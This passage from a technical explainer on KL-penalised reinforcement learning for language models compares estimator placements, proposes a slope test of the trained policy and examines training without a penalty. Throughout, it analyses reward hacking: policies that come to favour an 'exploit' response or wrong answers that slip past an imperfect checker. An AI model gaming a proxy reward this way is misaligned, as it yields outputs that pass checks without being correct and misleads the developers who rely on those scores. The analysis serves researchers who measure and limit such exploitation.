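The size of the effect depends on how far the policy is from its reference. In problems with 100 options, Tang and Munos found that training with k3 in the loss converged on the optimum for KL(π_ref, π), as the derivation predicts. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at a given KL, probably because the policy stayed near its reference. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter model, so that the two distributions started far apart.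 The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, but k3 in the loss made little progress.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four of the placements on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with β between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, some runs resembled training without a penalty and others became unstable. Training was stable with k3 in the loss and with k1 in the reward, and k1 in the reward gave better models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward gave average relative accuracy gains over k3 in the loss of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science tests. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

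Those experiments rewarded answers that a program could check, so they show which placement trains well but not which limits proxy exploitation. Comparing two placements at the same β is also not quite fair because they penalise different divergences. Liu and colleagues examined how much the penalty restrained the policy in a 1.5-billion-parameter model at β = 0.5. Runs with k1 in the loss were nearly indistinguishable from runs without a penalty, and k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) likewise found k2 the most stable loss for language models that generate text by diffusion.

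Before tuning β, a developer should check whether the configuration file puts the KL estimate in the reward or in a separate loss. The training libraries VeRL and SkyRL have an option for putting it in the reward. In OpenRLHF, developers put the k1 estimate in the reward by selecting the k1 estimator and leaving the separate KL loss off.

### A slope test for the trained policy

The closed form also allows a direct test of the finished policy, because at the optimum

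ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] = r̂(y)/β − ln Z.

A developer can plot the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's against the proxy reward, for several responses to one prompt. If training reached the optimum, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β. The next table gives the log ratios for four policies in the three-response example, where the developer intended β = 1, so the slope should be 1.

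| Policy | Ordinary (r̂ = 0) | Good (r̂ = 2) | Exploit (r̂ = 5) | Slope, ordinary to good | Slope, good to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended optimum | −0.58 | 1.42 | 4.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scores doubled by mistake | −3.34 | 0.66 | 6.66 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Optimum with k3 in the loss | −1.61 | −1.10 | 6.67 | 0.26 | 2.59 |
| One gradient step from the reference | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.18 | −0.06 |

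A straight line with the wrong slope suggests a scaling error. A penalty on KL(π_ref, π) would produce upward curvature. A shallow or irregular pattern suggests that training stopped early.

Some algorithms change the scale on purpose. According to Liu and colleagues, GRPO divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation σ but does not rescale the KL loss. Even with the correct gradient, the slope of the policy-to-reference log-probability ratio against the raw scores would then be 1/(βσ). At β = 0.5, the slope is 10 for a prompt with σ = 0.2 and 1 for a prompt with σ = 2, so training optimises most strongly on the prompts whose scores differ least. PPO implementations that subtract the penalty before normalising avoid this, because they scale both terms by the same factor.

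When the policy is close to the optimum, the scatter around the line can also be used to estimate KL(π, π_λ), which is approximately half the variance of the vertical distances from a line of slope 1/β. A standard deviation of 0.4 means a KL of about 0.08 nats, which lowers the penalised objective by 0.04 at β = 0.5.

Data from real networks will scatter more, and a single prompt may not be enough. If the distances scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 2 nats, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, 16 responses give the slope a standard error of about 0.5. That is enough to confirm a slope of 20 at β = 0.05, but barely enough to distinguish a slope of 2 from a slope of 1. Pooling 100 prompts reduces the error to about 0.05, provided that the developer first subtracts each prompt's average distance and average score, since every prompt has its own Z. The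 log probabilities for both models should come from the same software and temperature settings, because a consistent discrepancy of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens.

The test covers only the responses in the plot, and it cannot measure how good the proxy is. For example, the tilted policy at β = 0.5 lies exactly on its line but chooses the exploit 78% of the time.

### What the training path changes

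In the last row of the table, the good response gains more than the exploit, even though the exploit scores highest. The row shows one step of exact policy gradient with a learning rate of 1 and a separate parameter for each response. This step changes each parameter in proportion to the response's current probability times its lead over the average score. The exploit leads by 4.8 points and the good response by 1.8, but the good response is 99 times as common. In the family of tilted policies, the exploit's log probability would instead rise 2.7 times as fast as the good response's. A policy whose training stops early can therefore produce the exploit less often than a tilted policy with the same proxy reward.

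Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a general version of this for exact gradients, one prompt, a simple softmax policy and no KL penalty. If the proxy is wrong only about responses that are rare under the initial policy, training on it stays close to training on the true reward. For this guarantee to hold over longer training, those responses must start out exponentially rarer, by a factor of about 22,000 per unit of training time in the simplest case. Real networks also share parameters across responses, so a rare exploit can gain probability because it resembles more common responses, as when Pythia learned to repeat the word "the".

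Errors on low-scoring responses are also often harmless. A response that scores below the initial average generally loses probability, so the size of the error in its score matters little.

Some errors in the proxy reward help training. Suppose the initial policy often gives a mediocre answer and rarely an excellent one. Policy gradient can first shift probability to the mediocre answer and then take a very long time to move away from it. A proxy that underrates the mediocre answer avoids this delay. For the same reason, Shang and colleagues found that partial credit can hurt training when partly correct answers are much more common than correct ones. They also built measures of reward-model accuracy that weight mistakes by their likely harm. These measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

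A reward model's accuracy also doesn't show how quickly a policy will learn from it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to gain a given amount of reward grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the proxy reward among the initial policy's responses to a prompt. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. A policy can therefore learn slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly but scores them all nearly alike. In the paper's experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes worked better than training on the true reward because the proxy's scores varied more between responses.

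Low variance in the scores can look like a strong penalty. The slope test helps to tell them apart, because the slope is 1/β for a policy at its optimum and well below that for one that has hardly learned. Multiplying the scores by a constant speeds up learning, but β has to rise by the same factor to keep the optimum unchanged.

### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers leave out the penalty when a program can check the answer, such as by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open projects from 2025 for training reasoning models, both left it out. According to Shah and colleagues, the reasons given for doing so in DAPO were that the model can explore more freely and that training uses less memory, since it no longer needs a copy of the reference model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, mentions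 a related argument that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

Shah and colleagues' results partly support this. Lower values of β gave higher accuracy on mathematics, and training without a penalty did best on predicting the inputs and outputs of code. The argument is weaker when the check is unreliable. Shang and colleagues note that mathematics rewards usually ignore the intermediate steps and may parse an answer incorrectly, and that tests of code are always incomplete. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, accuracy collapsed without a penalty when a language model graded the mathematics.

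Without a KL penalty, clipping and a limited number of updates still slow the policy's movement away from the reference, but clipping does not limit the total change. If a token's probability can rise by 20% per round of sampling, it can rise a thousandfold in 38 rounds.

The penalty can also stabilise training. Large runs often update the policy on responses written by a version several updates older. Shah and colleagues found that such runs could become unstable without a penalty, while using the k1 estimator in the reward or k3 in the loss kept them stable at a β of only 0.005. Liu and colleagues cite ProRL, which keeps a KL penalty during long training runs and periodically resets the reference policy.

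Dymetman identifies a more basic problem with rewards that are 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise. Without a penalty, every policy that always gives valid answers earns the same maximum reward, whether it repeats one answer or keeps the reference's full variety. With a penalty, as β falls to zero, the optimum approaches a single policy that Dymetman calls the filtered model. This is the reference restricted to valid answers, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

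This matters for exploitation when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose the reference answers correctly 20% of the time and gives a wrong answer that passes the check 1% of the time. Under the tilted policy, the wrong answer's share never exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%, however small β is. Without a penalty, always giving that wrong answer is also optimal, and the outcome depends on the training path. If each response has its own parameter, policy gradient favours whichever passing response starts out most common. An exploit with a single wording could then become more common than a correct answer spread over 1,000 wordings, even though the correct answer started out 20 times as common overall.

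Binary rewards also make β easier to interpret, because each value of β corresponds to a target pass rate. The tilt multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). In this example, raising the pass rate from 21% to 95% requires β ≈ 0.23, and raising it to 99% requires β ≈ 0.17.

A very small β may still produce a narrow policy if the network cannot represent the filtered model. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies in an example with five possible answers, three of them valid. The first policy gives a valid answer 93% of the time and keeps the valid answers in almost their original proportions. The second gives a valid answer 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the penalised objective. Dymetman argues that this pressure towards narrow policies helps explain why models trained on verifiable rewards often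 do better with one attempt at a problem but worse with many, and suggests targeting the filtered model directly with a different divergence.

The slope test can detect this narrowing. With binary rewards, all valid answers to a prompt should have the same log ratio. For the filtered model in the faulty-checker example, that ratio is ln(1/0.21), or 1.56. If a few valid answers have much higher log ratios than the rest, training has concentrated on them because of something other than the reward or the penalty.
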